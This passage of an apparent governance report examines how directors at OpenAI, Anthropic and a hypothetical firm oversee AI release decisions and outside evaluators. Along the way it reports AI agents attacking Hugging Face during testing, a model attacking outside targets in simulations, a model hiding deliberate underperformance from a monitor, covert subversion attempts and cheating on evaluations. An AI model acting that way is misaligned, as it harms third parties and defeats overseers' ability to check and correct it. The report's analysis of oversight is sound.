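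Keeping the committee in the Foundation makes the legal protection for OpenAI Group's directors less certain when they rely on it. The Foundation is a Delaware corporation, so its own directors can rely on the committee under Section 141(e) unless its certificate provides otherwise. But the committee does not belong to OpenAI Group's board, so the company's directors might have to treat its members as outside experts, whom someone must have selected with reasonable care on the company's behalf. Kolter would easily pass a test of competence in AI evaluation, but the retired general and the former Sony lawyer whom OpenAI named in 2024 might not. A court could well find this distinction too technical, because most of the people involved sit on both boards.

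Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, thought the committee was meant to have a "pretty active role" under the agreement, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). A critic quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The critic was judging what the nonprofit had done so far, while Bartlett was describing what the committee may do.

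### How a release reaches the committee

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate approves or rejects the recommendation. The board's safety committee oversees these decisions and may intervene.

If Larkfield worked this way, its advisory group would see a score of 58 per cent against a threshold of 65 and might recommend no further action. The chief executive would accept the recommendation and use the slide to brief the committee. The committee could stop the launch even though the model scored below the threshold. But its members would want a reason to overrule both the advisory group and the chief executive, and they would not have seen page 31.

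A safety committee might not hear about smaller releases. OpenAI promised in 2024 to brief its committee on the evaluations for "major" releases, and executives presumably decide which ones are major. An upgrade that looks minor commercially can still make a model better at something dangerous.

It is also hard to tell which rules are in force. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting it because models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds the company had imagined, but Not For Private Gain pointed out in September 2026 that the April 2025 version was still current. That version doesn't reflect the split between the Foundation and the company, or the committee's power to stop a release that the thresholds allow, so a director who consulted only the framework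 would underestimate her own authority.

OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, though it has since written the Frontier Governance Framework for legal purposes. But according to Not For Private Gain, the company risks penalties under California's SB 53 if it breaks the Frontier Governance Framework, which does not make the Safety Advisory Group responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold or whether its safeguards are sufficient. If this reading is right, the step the committee most depends on is largely voluntary.

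OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes more recent practice. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release. The company has introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee.

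The word "may" doesn't necessarily conflict with the approval right. Many of these decisions concern training or internal use, and part-time directors could not examine them all. But if executives choose which decisions go to the committee, they also largely control how effective its approval right is.

Lack of time also limits what a committee can check. It is much better suited to deciding whether a release should go ahead than to checking overnight whether a model has reached a risk threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached the critical level for hacking. It had come to that view only "last night", based on expert assessments and evaluations from the previous few days, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Directors could hardly have tested that judgement before it became public. They had longer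 to consider what should follow from it, because more than three weeks passed before OpenAI confirmed it.

### What OpenAI's committee can find out for itself

Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He also receives all the information the company's directors regularly get, plus anything else they are given about safety and security. This should prevent executives from telling the company's board something without telling him, but it can't help if they tell neither the board nor him.

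A more promising right in the memorandum requires OpenAI Group to provide staff, models and research free of charge when the Foundation reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. As written, this would let the committee borrow engineers to rerun a suspicious test, or to spend another two weeks on elicitation before a launch.

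It is unknown whether the committee has ever done so. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, so his testimony doesn't show that he thinks the committee has no job. OpenAI discloses little about the committee, which could have help that hasn't been made public. But if its members have no staff of their own, they need the company's employees to answer every follow-up question.

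The critics also could not establish whether the committee had heard about OpenAI's earlier failures to contain its models before the company's AI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The attack happened during testing, so a committee informed only before releases would have learned of the danger too late.

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. From 2017 to 2021 he had led research at OpenAI on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit in the same field, and evaluated advanced models at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

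According to a footnote in the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, Christiano will recuse himself, in his role as a senior technical adviser, from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He holds that title at the government centre, so the recusal seems to apply to his work there and not to the committee, where it would leave him with almost nothing to do. The drawback is that the government can no longer use him to evaluate any company's models.

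The appointment also bears on a promise about independence. By late October 2026, the Foundation needed a second director, besides Kolter, who was not on the company's board. Not For Private Gain, writing before the appointment, complained that the Foundation did not have one. Christiano fits Delaware's version of the promise, which requires at least two such directors on the Foundation's board. California's version refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP is the nonprofit). If "current" means at the time the parties signed in October 2025, he doesn't qualify, because he joined later. California may well accept him anyway, since he serves the term's purpose at least as well as an existing director who gave up a seat on the company's board.

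### Anthropic's directors, trustees and founders

Anthropic relies more on the choice of directors as a check. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is the designated safety officer, approve a risk report before directors receive it. The board must explicitly approve any report that relies heavily on an argument from marginal risk.

This rule sends the board arguments that executives have an obvious incentive to accept, but someone has to notice when a decision relies heavily on such an argument. Suppose Larkfield adopted the same rule. Its chief executive mentions the competitor in the one-page summary, while the 40-page report covers only the model's score. Anyone who read only the report would conclude that the launch doesn't need the board's explicit approval, even if the competitor is the main reason executives feel comfortable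 launching.

A company's board can overrule its chief executive on a release whenever it chooses, without a special rule. Anthropic's directors could therefore stop a release after reading a risk report that they did not have to approve. In practice, though, reversing a decision that two senior executives have already made is harder than withholding an approval that the executives need.

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carried Reuters' account of Anthropic's share filing, its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is known for AI research. Narasimhan's work involves deciding whether trial evidence is good enough to put a risky product on the market, which is closer to the board's problem than most directors' experience.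 He would still need help to judge whether evaluators had drawn out a model's full ability. The committee's two members can't outvote the rest of the board, so they have to persuade the other directors unless the board has given the committee power over releases.

The directors answer to two other groups. One is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect and remove a majority of the board through a special class of shares, according to Anthropic's filing. The Trust is meant to have five trustees, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the Trust acts through the board and cannot directly dismiss the chief executive.

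The trust's power to appoint directors is therefore a poor tool for stopping a particular launch. The trustees would have to replace some directors, and the new ones would have to understand the model well enough to vote against it. The trust can do more by choosing directors who can read a risk report or who will insist on getting help with one. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That may be a fair description of its purpose, but if the trust doesn't supply AI expertise, the board has to find it elsewhere.

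The seven co-founders jointly own a company whose single share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Any four founders can decide how to cast those votes, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If they can't reach a majority, the votes are generally split in the same proportion as the ordinary shareholders' votes, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. The arrangement starts to wind down once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days.

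Shareholders don't vote on whether to release a model, so this share gives the founders no direct control over a launch. They have more influence as executives and directors. Dario Amodei is the chief executive and a director. His sister Daniela Amodei is the president, chairs the board and sits on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq's rules would usually prevent her from serving on that committee, but companies under a controlling holder are exempt. Two of the directors who hear the company's case for a release are therefore also responsible for making it.

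Thezvi also reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The employees get special shares that let them vote only on certain matters. If he is right, the trustees are secure in ordinary disagreements but could be overruled in the one where their independence mattered most. The employees would then have the deciding role, and they might side with the trust if they thought a launch was dangerous, but many also own shares that would gain value from it.

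Both companies' arrangements are unusual. At Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, AI models are one business among several, and directors have to divide their time between safety evaluations and many other subjects. Stelling and colleagues found that developers' frameworks often leave it unclear who has the final decision. Directors at such a company may need to ask whether a decision about a model will reach them at all before they ask what they may rely on.

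### Whether the directors should be experts

An expert can judge answers about grading or elicitation that a layperson would have to take on trust. At Larkfield, the professor of machine learning would know that a score still rising on the ninth day is a bad sign, and could tell whether the evaluators had tried the obvious improvements. The executives would also find it harder to satisfy her with an answer that only sounds right. Perhaps most usefully, she would know what was missing from the briefing, which is very hard for a layperson to see.

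But expertise in AI covers only part of the subject. Kolter's research on the robustness of models is highly relevant to whether attackers can get past OpenAI's safeguards, and much less relevant to what a novice could achieve in a laboratory. Larkfield's professor is in the same position. If she says that the test was well designed and her colleagues take this as an expert's opinion that the model can't help make a weapon, they have relied on her for something outside her competence.

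Committee members may defer to an expert even on questions she is no better placed to judge than they are. If two lay members vote with her because she is the expert, the committee's three votes reflect one person's judgment. This was particularly likely at OpenAI before Christiano arrived, because Kolter chaired the committee, had the technical knowledge and held the special right to information. Christiano can now disagree with him on equal terms. A second expert helps less if the two settle on a common view before the committee meets.

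Larkfield could reduce the deference with little effort. Before the committee meets, each member could write down how likely they think it is that the model has crossed the threshold, and why. Suppose the professor writes 5 per cent and the judge writes 30 because he has read the warning on page 31. The judge may be wrong about the number, but the professor now has to explain why the warning doesn't worry her. If she had spoken first, he would probably have kept quiet.

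The supply of experts is also small, and many of them have ties to the companies. Christiano used to work for OpenAI and was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. These ties could make him more sympathetic to the people he oversees, or better able to tell when they are misleading him. His public statements suggest that he is willing to disagree. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at roughly 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three. He also wrote that joining was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".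 By that standard, his appointment alone is not a reason to trust OpenAI's evaluations.

Overlap between the boards is a more serious weakness than a shortage of experts. In September 2026, every Foundation director except Kolter and Christiano also sat on the company's board. Their legal duty on safety is the same in both roles, so they have no formal conflict. But a director who has just approved a sales plan that depends on a launch will find it awkward to stop that launch. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, which may remind them of this problem but doesn't remove it.

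The one benefit of overlap is that a director on the company's board learns more about what is going on than an outsider would. Kolter's right to observe gives him much of the same knowledge without a vote in the company's business. If that works for him, it would presumably work for the other committee members, and OpenAI could take them off the company's board.

It is harder still to know whether the committee uses its authority well. Kolter testified on 12 May 2026 that it had "formally requested a delay" of models twice, and that its requests for more data had delayed releases on many other occasions. He said nobody had pushed back. This is the best public evidence that the committee does more than listen, and it partly answers the critic who called the nonprofit's control illusory. But Kolter was describing his own committee, and the public doesn't know which models he meant or what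 was wrong with them. A company can easily accept a two-day delay to fix a report, so his testimony doesn't show how it would respond if the committee tried to cancel a product.

A committee that never stops a release may be weak, or the executives may be holding back bad models because they expect the committee to object. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra fits the second explanation, but its executives might have done the same without a committee. Frequent stops could mean either that the committee was vigilant or that the executives kept sending it models that weren't ready.

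Under its agreement with California, OpenAI Group must publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward its mission, and the first was due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain wants the report to disclose when and how the committee required safeguards or delayed a model, and what staff and money the committee had. For each delay, OpenAI could also disclose how long it lasted, what the committee had asked for, and whether the answer changed the release. If the evaluators then ran another test and got a higher score, that would show the committee had found a problem. If the company only rewrote the slides, the committee probably did nothing more than delay the release.

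## Relying on outside evaluators and auditors

Even if the board protects its internal auditor carefully, she still works for Larkfield, so a director might want an opinion from someone who doesn't. Suppose that on the Tuesday before the launch, a director proposes an "external review" of the model and the others agree. They may each have a different service in mind, because people in the AI industry use the phrase for at least four.

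### Four services that share a name

An outside organisation can test the model, review the developer's report, check whether the developer kept to its safety framework, or audit the developer's controls. Testing produces new evidence. The other services provide assurance, meaning that someone who did not do the work gives an opinion on whether to trust a claim or process.

| Service | What the outsider would do at Larkfield | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
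|---|---|---|---|
| New tests | Put its own questions to the model, after its own elicitation | The model can or can't do certain things under those conditions | Whether Larkfield followed its own policy |
| Review of the developer's report | Read the 40 pages and the records behind them | The evidence justifies the conclusion "below the threshold" | What the model would do in a better test |
| Compliance check | Compare what Larkfield did with its safety framework | Larkfield ran the tests and obtained the approvals it had promised | Whether those promises were adequate |
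| Audit of controls | Examine over some months whether grading checks and reporting lines work | Larkfield's process usually catches errors and passes on warnings | Whether the result for this model is right |

None of these four checks determines how much danger is acceptable, and they could easily lead to different verdicts on the same launch. A laboratory with a month and better tools might get Larkfield's model to score 71 per cent, well above the company's 65 per cent limit. Someone reviewing the report would see that the warning on page 31 weakens the conclusion, but wouldn't know the true score. A compliance check could find no breach, because Larkfield ran the test it had promised to run before launching and the model scored under 65. An auditor of controls wouldn't assess the biology, but would object that the warning was missing from the slide.

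If the chief executive tells the board that an independent review found no problems, directors should ask what kind of problem the reviewer could have found.

Boards should also ask who received the findings first. At Larkfield, a laboratory would probably send its results to the evaluation team, and a reviewer would send comments to the people who wrote the report. The legal department would receive the compliance check, and an auditor of controls might report to the managers who run them. All of these recipients have some reason to soften bad news before passing it on. The board can prevent this by requiring in each contract that its safety committee receive the full findings at the same time as management.

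### The terms of the work

Outside evaluators can judge only what the developer lets them see. Anthropic, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), explains that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows more to outside evaluators, who publish their evidence and conclusions. Apollo Research, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), warns that such arrangements "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

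The time available limits which outside services a board can use. Apollo had three days with Astra before its release and drew only weak conclusions. Larkfield's directors have two days. A laboratory could not set up a proper biology test by Thursday, but an experienced reviewer could read the report, look at a sample of transcripts and question the evaluators. If the directors want new tests, they have to postpone the launch.

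If a company can block reviews it dislikes, the published ones will look better than the full set, so a favourable review is weaker evidence. METR used to submit some of its evaluation reports to companies for approval. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from a pilot in which the participating companies had no right to approve the industry-level publication. METR called this a meaningful improvement but said the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. Directors, unlike the public, can ask for an evaluator's report as it was written before the company's lawyers saw it.

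Whoever chooses and pays an evaluator can usually replace it with a more agreeable one. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic consults its board about external reviewers and needs the Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval for them. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in the company. The policy also says reviewers should not be teams whose revenue and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

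When a trust with no stake in the launch approves the reviewers, the board can more easily prove that it chose its outside experts carefully, as Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law requires.

Anthropic has been less careful about getting outside reviewers' findings to its board in time. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer see "any available external feedback" before they approve a risk report, but the policy doesn't require them to pass it on to the board and the Trust along with the internal criticism. In a full external review, the reviewer gets the report within a week of the board receiving it and has 30 days to comment publicly, so directors may not see the reviewer's objections until about five weeks after they get the report. Anthropic says it will try to work toward finishing external reviews before the board's own review, and may later require this.

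A full review is also compulsory only when a risk report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would consider important in judging the risk. Directors have some influence over the second condition, which is met if the board, the Trust, the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer thinks the public version omits too much. The Trust can also request a review of any risk report, and the directors could ask it to do so.

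### What METR found in a risk report

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, starting with a pilot in October 2025. The most instructive review covers a section of the February 2026 report on the danger that AI models might automate scientific research. Very fast progress in fields such as weapons development, or in AI itself, could threaten international security. Anthropic argued that the risk of such a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or any less capable Anthropic model was very low.

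Most of Anthropic's tests of a model's ability to work alone had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance of less than 50 per cent.

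Eleven employees gave that answer. Anthropic then contacted the other five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

METR saw much more than the public did. Anthropic gave it the survey questions, details of the follow-ups, an internal review of the report and some results of its monitoring for faster AI progress. METR also drew on material from an earlier review of a report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, for which METR (2026) had received an unredacted version. With this access, it raised several objections:

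- An employee who thought there was a 45 per cent chance that the model could do the job would have given the same answer as one who thought there was none. The survey therefore could not establish that the risk was very low.
- One of the five employees had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic had counted this person as a no.
- Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on them, but it received only summaries of the conversations.
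- The survey's introduction told employees that the company would use it to rule the threshold "out or in", and a heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". This wording might have encouraged low answers.
- Even if humans still chose the direction of research, a model that did everything else could speed up AI progress dramatically. Showing that full automation was unlikely did not deal with that danger.

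The one-sided follow-up is the same mistake as rechecking only the answers that Larkfield's grader had marked correct. The final count at Anthropic looked unanimous, so an outsider could detect the mistake only by seeing how the company had obtained the answers.

METR (2026) found the evidence in the report inadequate and wrote that it would "likely disagree" with the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had only that evidence. It still agreed with the conclusion because its own tests had found that Opus 4.6 could not do research in the key fields, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating any of those fields.

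A director who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic would have missed the main finding, even though the statement was true. METR's agreement also drew on months of public use without harm. No such record exists before a launch, so METR's later agreement is weak evidence of whether a board could have justified the release with what was known at the time.

The changes to the report were small. METR expected Anthropic to correct the claim about the missing answer and to say that the survey had assumed only "modest" improvements to the model's tools. It therefore dropped one significant and one minor objection in an updated version of its review. It kept its criticisms of the range of answers and of the argument about full automation. For future surveys, METR recommended more participants, neutral wording and an option for a chance below 1 per cent. The board could check the next survey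 for each of these.

METR began work on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of its disagreements on 25 March, and published the review on 8 May. At that speed, a review could finish between two major launches but not between a final evaluation and the launch. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it requested no redactions. METR was free to say that it was reviewing the report, so a veto would have been hard to hide.

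METR did not look deeply into Anthropic's assumption that AI research would be automated before research on biological weapons or hacking, because it lacked expertise in those fields. Directors therefore can't reasonably rely on METR's review to support that assumption.

### A government's test

The British government funds the AI Security Institute, so developers don't pay it for its findings, but it usually depends on them for access to unreleased models. Its simulated hacking exercises with Astra, in which the model sometimes attacked outside targets, are an example of the first service in the table. A reviewer who only read a developer's documents could easily miss such behaviour if the developer had never tested for it.

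The finding is evidence of how the model behaved in those exercises, but not of whether OpenAI followed its own framework in deciding to release the model. A developer's directors should ask for a government institute's findings directly, including any caveats. Here, for example, the institute was unsure how far Astra's awareness of the simulation explained its attacks. An executive could use such a caveat to dismiss the result, or leave it out to make the result sound worse.

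### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give teams of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have. The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

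On 15 October, Anthropic announced that METR had started work. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing the redacted material. These terms are much better than the spring terms. Reuters reports that they followed negotiations in which Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

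METR may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Lack of access to the architecture could matter for safety, because evaluators may have to infer from a model's behaviour whether a new design has made the model's reasoning harder to read.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio broader rights after this review. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture. If Larkfield had the same arrangement, its biology test would go to the outsiders with the weakest right to publish, so its directors would have more reason to ask them directly for their findings.

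OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at the company examining four claims about covert attempts by models to subvert their developers: that training did not reward such attempts, that tests do not elicit them, that none have occurred during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind them. This is more useful to a board than a general review because directors will get a separate assessment of each claim. The last claim is directly relevant to OpenAI's finding that Astra can usually hide deliberate underperformance from a monitor.

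OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. A stricter rule covers what employees say, which Apollo can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a monitoring system was off for a week, and no log survives. If OpenAI refuses to confirm this, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in keeping rumours out of a published report, but that gives its safety committee no reason to avoid hearing them, and the committee could ask Apollo for a private briefing.

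In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge, because the evaluators receive selected material for particular projects rather than an employee's access. That criticism seems right, though OpenAI could still expand access after this first phase.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that the company can revoke METR's authority at will. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks, but a bank has no power to remove its supervisors.

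Anthropic's policy on risk reports partly addresses the complaint about closeness. It bars reviewers, and anyone above them in their organisation, from having family or romantic relationships with people at Anthropic or living with them, but it doesn't bar friendships or shared offices. Gyges's point about revocable access is harder to answer. METR can tell directors what it finds, which is valuable, but it can't make them act and may not be able to stay if the company wants it to leave.

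### What the law requires so far

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act requires developers of the most advanced models to hire an independent third party for a yearly audit if they earned more than $500 million in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties concerning safety frameworks and audits begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). A developer that first qualifies after that has 90 days to comply.

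Under Illinois's SB0315, the auditor must be independent and suitably experienced, and must get all the necessary materials, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The law also sets rules for reporting, keeping and publishing the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, according to Wilson Sonsini.

The audit covers compliance with the law's requirements for a developer's safety framework, so a company with modest promises could pass more easily than one with ambitious ones. Stelling and colleagues found that it is often hard to tell whether a company has kept a vague commitment. An auditor can establish whether Larkfield ran a test before launch. But if the framework requires only "appropriate" elicitation, the auditor will struggle to determine whether nine days broke that commitment. Larkfield's directors could make the audit more useful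 by approving a framework that specifies a minimum number of days.

Two Californian bills took other approaches. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, which would have given developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. Neither bill had created a duty to commission an audit by July 2026, when DLA Piper described Illinois's law as the only American AI law that required one.

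A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. Virginia has ordered only a study of whether a similar system would work. Licensing would make it harder for a developer to choose a lenient auditor, a practice Illinois tries to prevent through rules on independence.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, OpenAI and four other technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, provides for an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would face embarrassment but no legal penalty. By Anthropic's account, the companies pledged to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators". Under that wording, a company could meet the pledge with a team that tests its models but never examines its controls. OpenAI presents its agreements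 with Apollo and the others as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, and thezvi thinks this is plausible.

The accord's two measures, an external auditor and a board committee, could reinforce each other if used well. An auditor who reported to the committee would give its members information that didn't come from executives, and the committee could protect the auditor from dismissal. If the auditor reports to the chief executive instead, the committee may gain little from the auditor's work.

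### What financial auditors have that AI evaluators lack

Few directors could verify their company's accounts themselves, so boards already rely on outside auditors. Outside evaluations of AI models differ from financial audits in ways that help explain why the evaluations deserve less confidence.

| | Accounts of a company listed in the United States | Safety of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Detailed accounting rules, and separate standards for how auditors gather evidence | Evaluators mostly choose their own tests and methods |
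| Who appoints the auditor | A committee of independent directors, which also sets the pay | Usually the developer's management |
| Independence | Legal rules on financial, family and business ties | The developer's policy, a contract or the evaluator's own rules |
| Consequences of bad work | Sanctions from a public regulator and lawsuits from investors | Mostly damage to reputation |
| Frequency | Every year, whether or not managers want an audit | When the developer agrees, until Illinois's requirement begins |

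Two competent financial auditors who examine the same accounts usually reach similar conclusions because they follow settled standards. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted cheating. No industry standard specifies which figure to use, so another evaluator could have published either one without breaking any rule.

Financial auditors have a reason to resist a client who wants a favourable opinion, because investors can sue an accounting firm that certifies false accounts in a prospectus. An AI evaluator that wrongly clears a model seldom faces a comparable risk. Small nonprofit evaluators could hardly pay damages for a catastrophe, and the threat of lawsuits might drive them out of the field. Evaluators could more realistically accept liability for false statements about their own work, such as claiming to have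 read transcripts they had not read.

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress made the audit committees of listed companies directly responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing auditors. A developer's board could copy this arrangement now, without better science or a new law. Larkfield's safety committee could choose the laboratory, approve its fee and hear its results without executives present. This would remove much of management's influence, but the evaluators would still know that the company paying them wanted its launch to go ahead.

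Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to supply some of the missing standards. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that they plan a standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. A private organisation also writes American accounting rules, but a federal regulator oversees it and can overrule it. The largest developers may write technically better standards than a legislature would, since they know the models best, but they would also have an interest in standards that their own models can meet.

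### Whether audits should be compulsory

When outside review is voluntary, the companies that most need it can decline it. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve developers they studied a score of zero for involving internal auditors, and called independent oversight mechanisms "largely absent". A legal duty to undergo review would also help careful companies, because a chief executive could no longer argue that an audit would slow the company down while a competitor avoided one.

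Yoshino and Lemos (2026), both members of the Oversight Board, propose an alternative in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that companies could adopt without legislation. They recommend independent bodies with funding that a company can't take back, members whom it can't dismiss without cause, and the power to make some binding decisions. Meta launched the Oversight Board in 2019 to review its decisions about users' posts. The board has made more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations, and Meta has adopted about three-quarters of the recommendations at least in part, by the board's own count. This shows that a company can accept some outside control. However, restoring one post costs Meta almost nothing, while a developer that let outsiders stop a launch could lose a great deal of money, so it would probably need much more persuasion.

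Opponents of compulsory audits can point out that the methods are immature. If evaluators don't know how often their tests miss a dangerous ability, a law requiring them to declare models safe or unsafe would force them to express confidence they don't have. This is a good objection to compulsory certification of models, but it applies much less to compliance checks and audits of controls. An auditor can compare minutes, emails and test records with a company's promises, and can trace whether a warning reached the board, without settling disputes about how to elicit a model's abilities.

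Qualified evaluators are also scarce. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used METR, so a flaw in its methods could mislead both boards. If a law suddenly required audits of every large developer, some would have to hire auditing firms that knew little about AI. Illinois has reduced this problem by limiting the audit to compliance and delaying it until 2028. Because of the delay, developers will release many more models before the first required audit.

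The most serious objection is that an audit can falsely reassure directors. Suppose Larkfield passes its compliance audit, and the chief executive tells the directors that independent auditors have approved the company's safety work. In the earlier example, a clean test result left a 2.4 per cent chance that the model was dangerous. An auditor who confirmed only that Larkfield had run the promised test would barely change that figure, but the directors might feel much safer and ask fewer questions about page 31.

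Even so, compulsory compliance audits seem worthwhile because they make it harder for a company to ignore its own policy. Directors could guard against the false comfort by requiring the auditor to state on the first page which conclusions the audit does not support. For Larkfield, the auditor would state there that it had not tested the model and had no opinion on whether the model could help a novice make a weapon.

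## The duty to monitor and to act on warning signs

Suppose an auditor warns Larkfield's directors about page 31, and they file the warning and launch without acting on it. Delaware law addresses this kind of failure through the oversight duty, also called the Caremark duty. Directors must try in good faith to set up a system that reports serious risks to them, monitor it, and respond to what it shows. The right to rely on reports protects directors when they make a decision, but the oversight duty also applies when they make none, whether because no warning reached them or because they didn't act on one.

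### Two ways to breach the duty

The duty is named after a 1996 Delaware Court of Chancery ruling about Caremark, a health-care company. Ten years later the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed it in *Stone v. Ritter*, a case about a bank. Directors breach the duty if they set up no system at all for reporting or controlling risk, or if they have a system but consciously fail to monitor it, and so prevent themselves from learning of problems that need their attention.

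Both kinds of breach require bad faith. In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), a suit against directors of the software company SolarWinds, the Delaware Court of Chancery said that directors act in bad faith if they intentionally pursue some purpose other than the company's good, intend to break the law, or know they have a duty to act and intentionally don't. Gross negligence is not enough, because the directors must have known that they were not doing their job.

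An exculpation clause does not cover bad faith, so a breach of the oversight duty is one of the few grounds on which directors might have to pay damages for a safety failure. Shareholders rarely win such claims. The court in *Caremark* called the theory behind them "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff.

Shareholders bring these suits on the company's behalf and must first show that the board could not fairly decide whether the company should sue, usually because too many directors face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves. The best-known rulings come from this early stage, when the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true. They explain what conduct would be a breach if proved, but do not establish that any director committed one.

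### Boards that allegedly had no system

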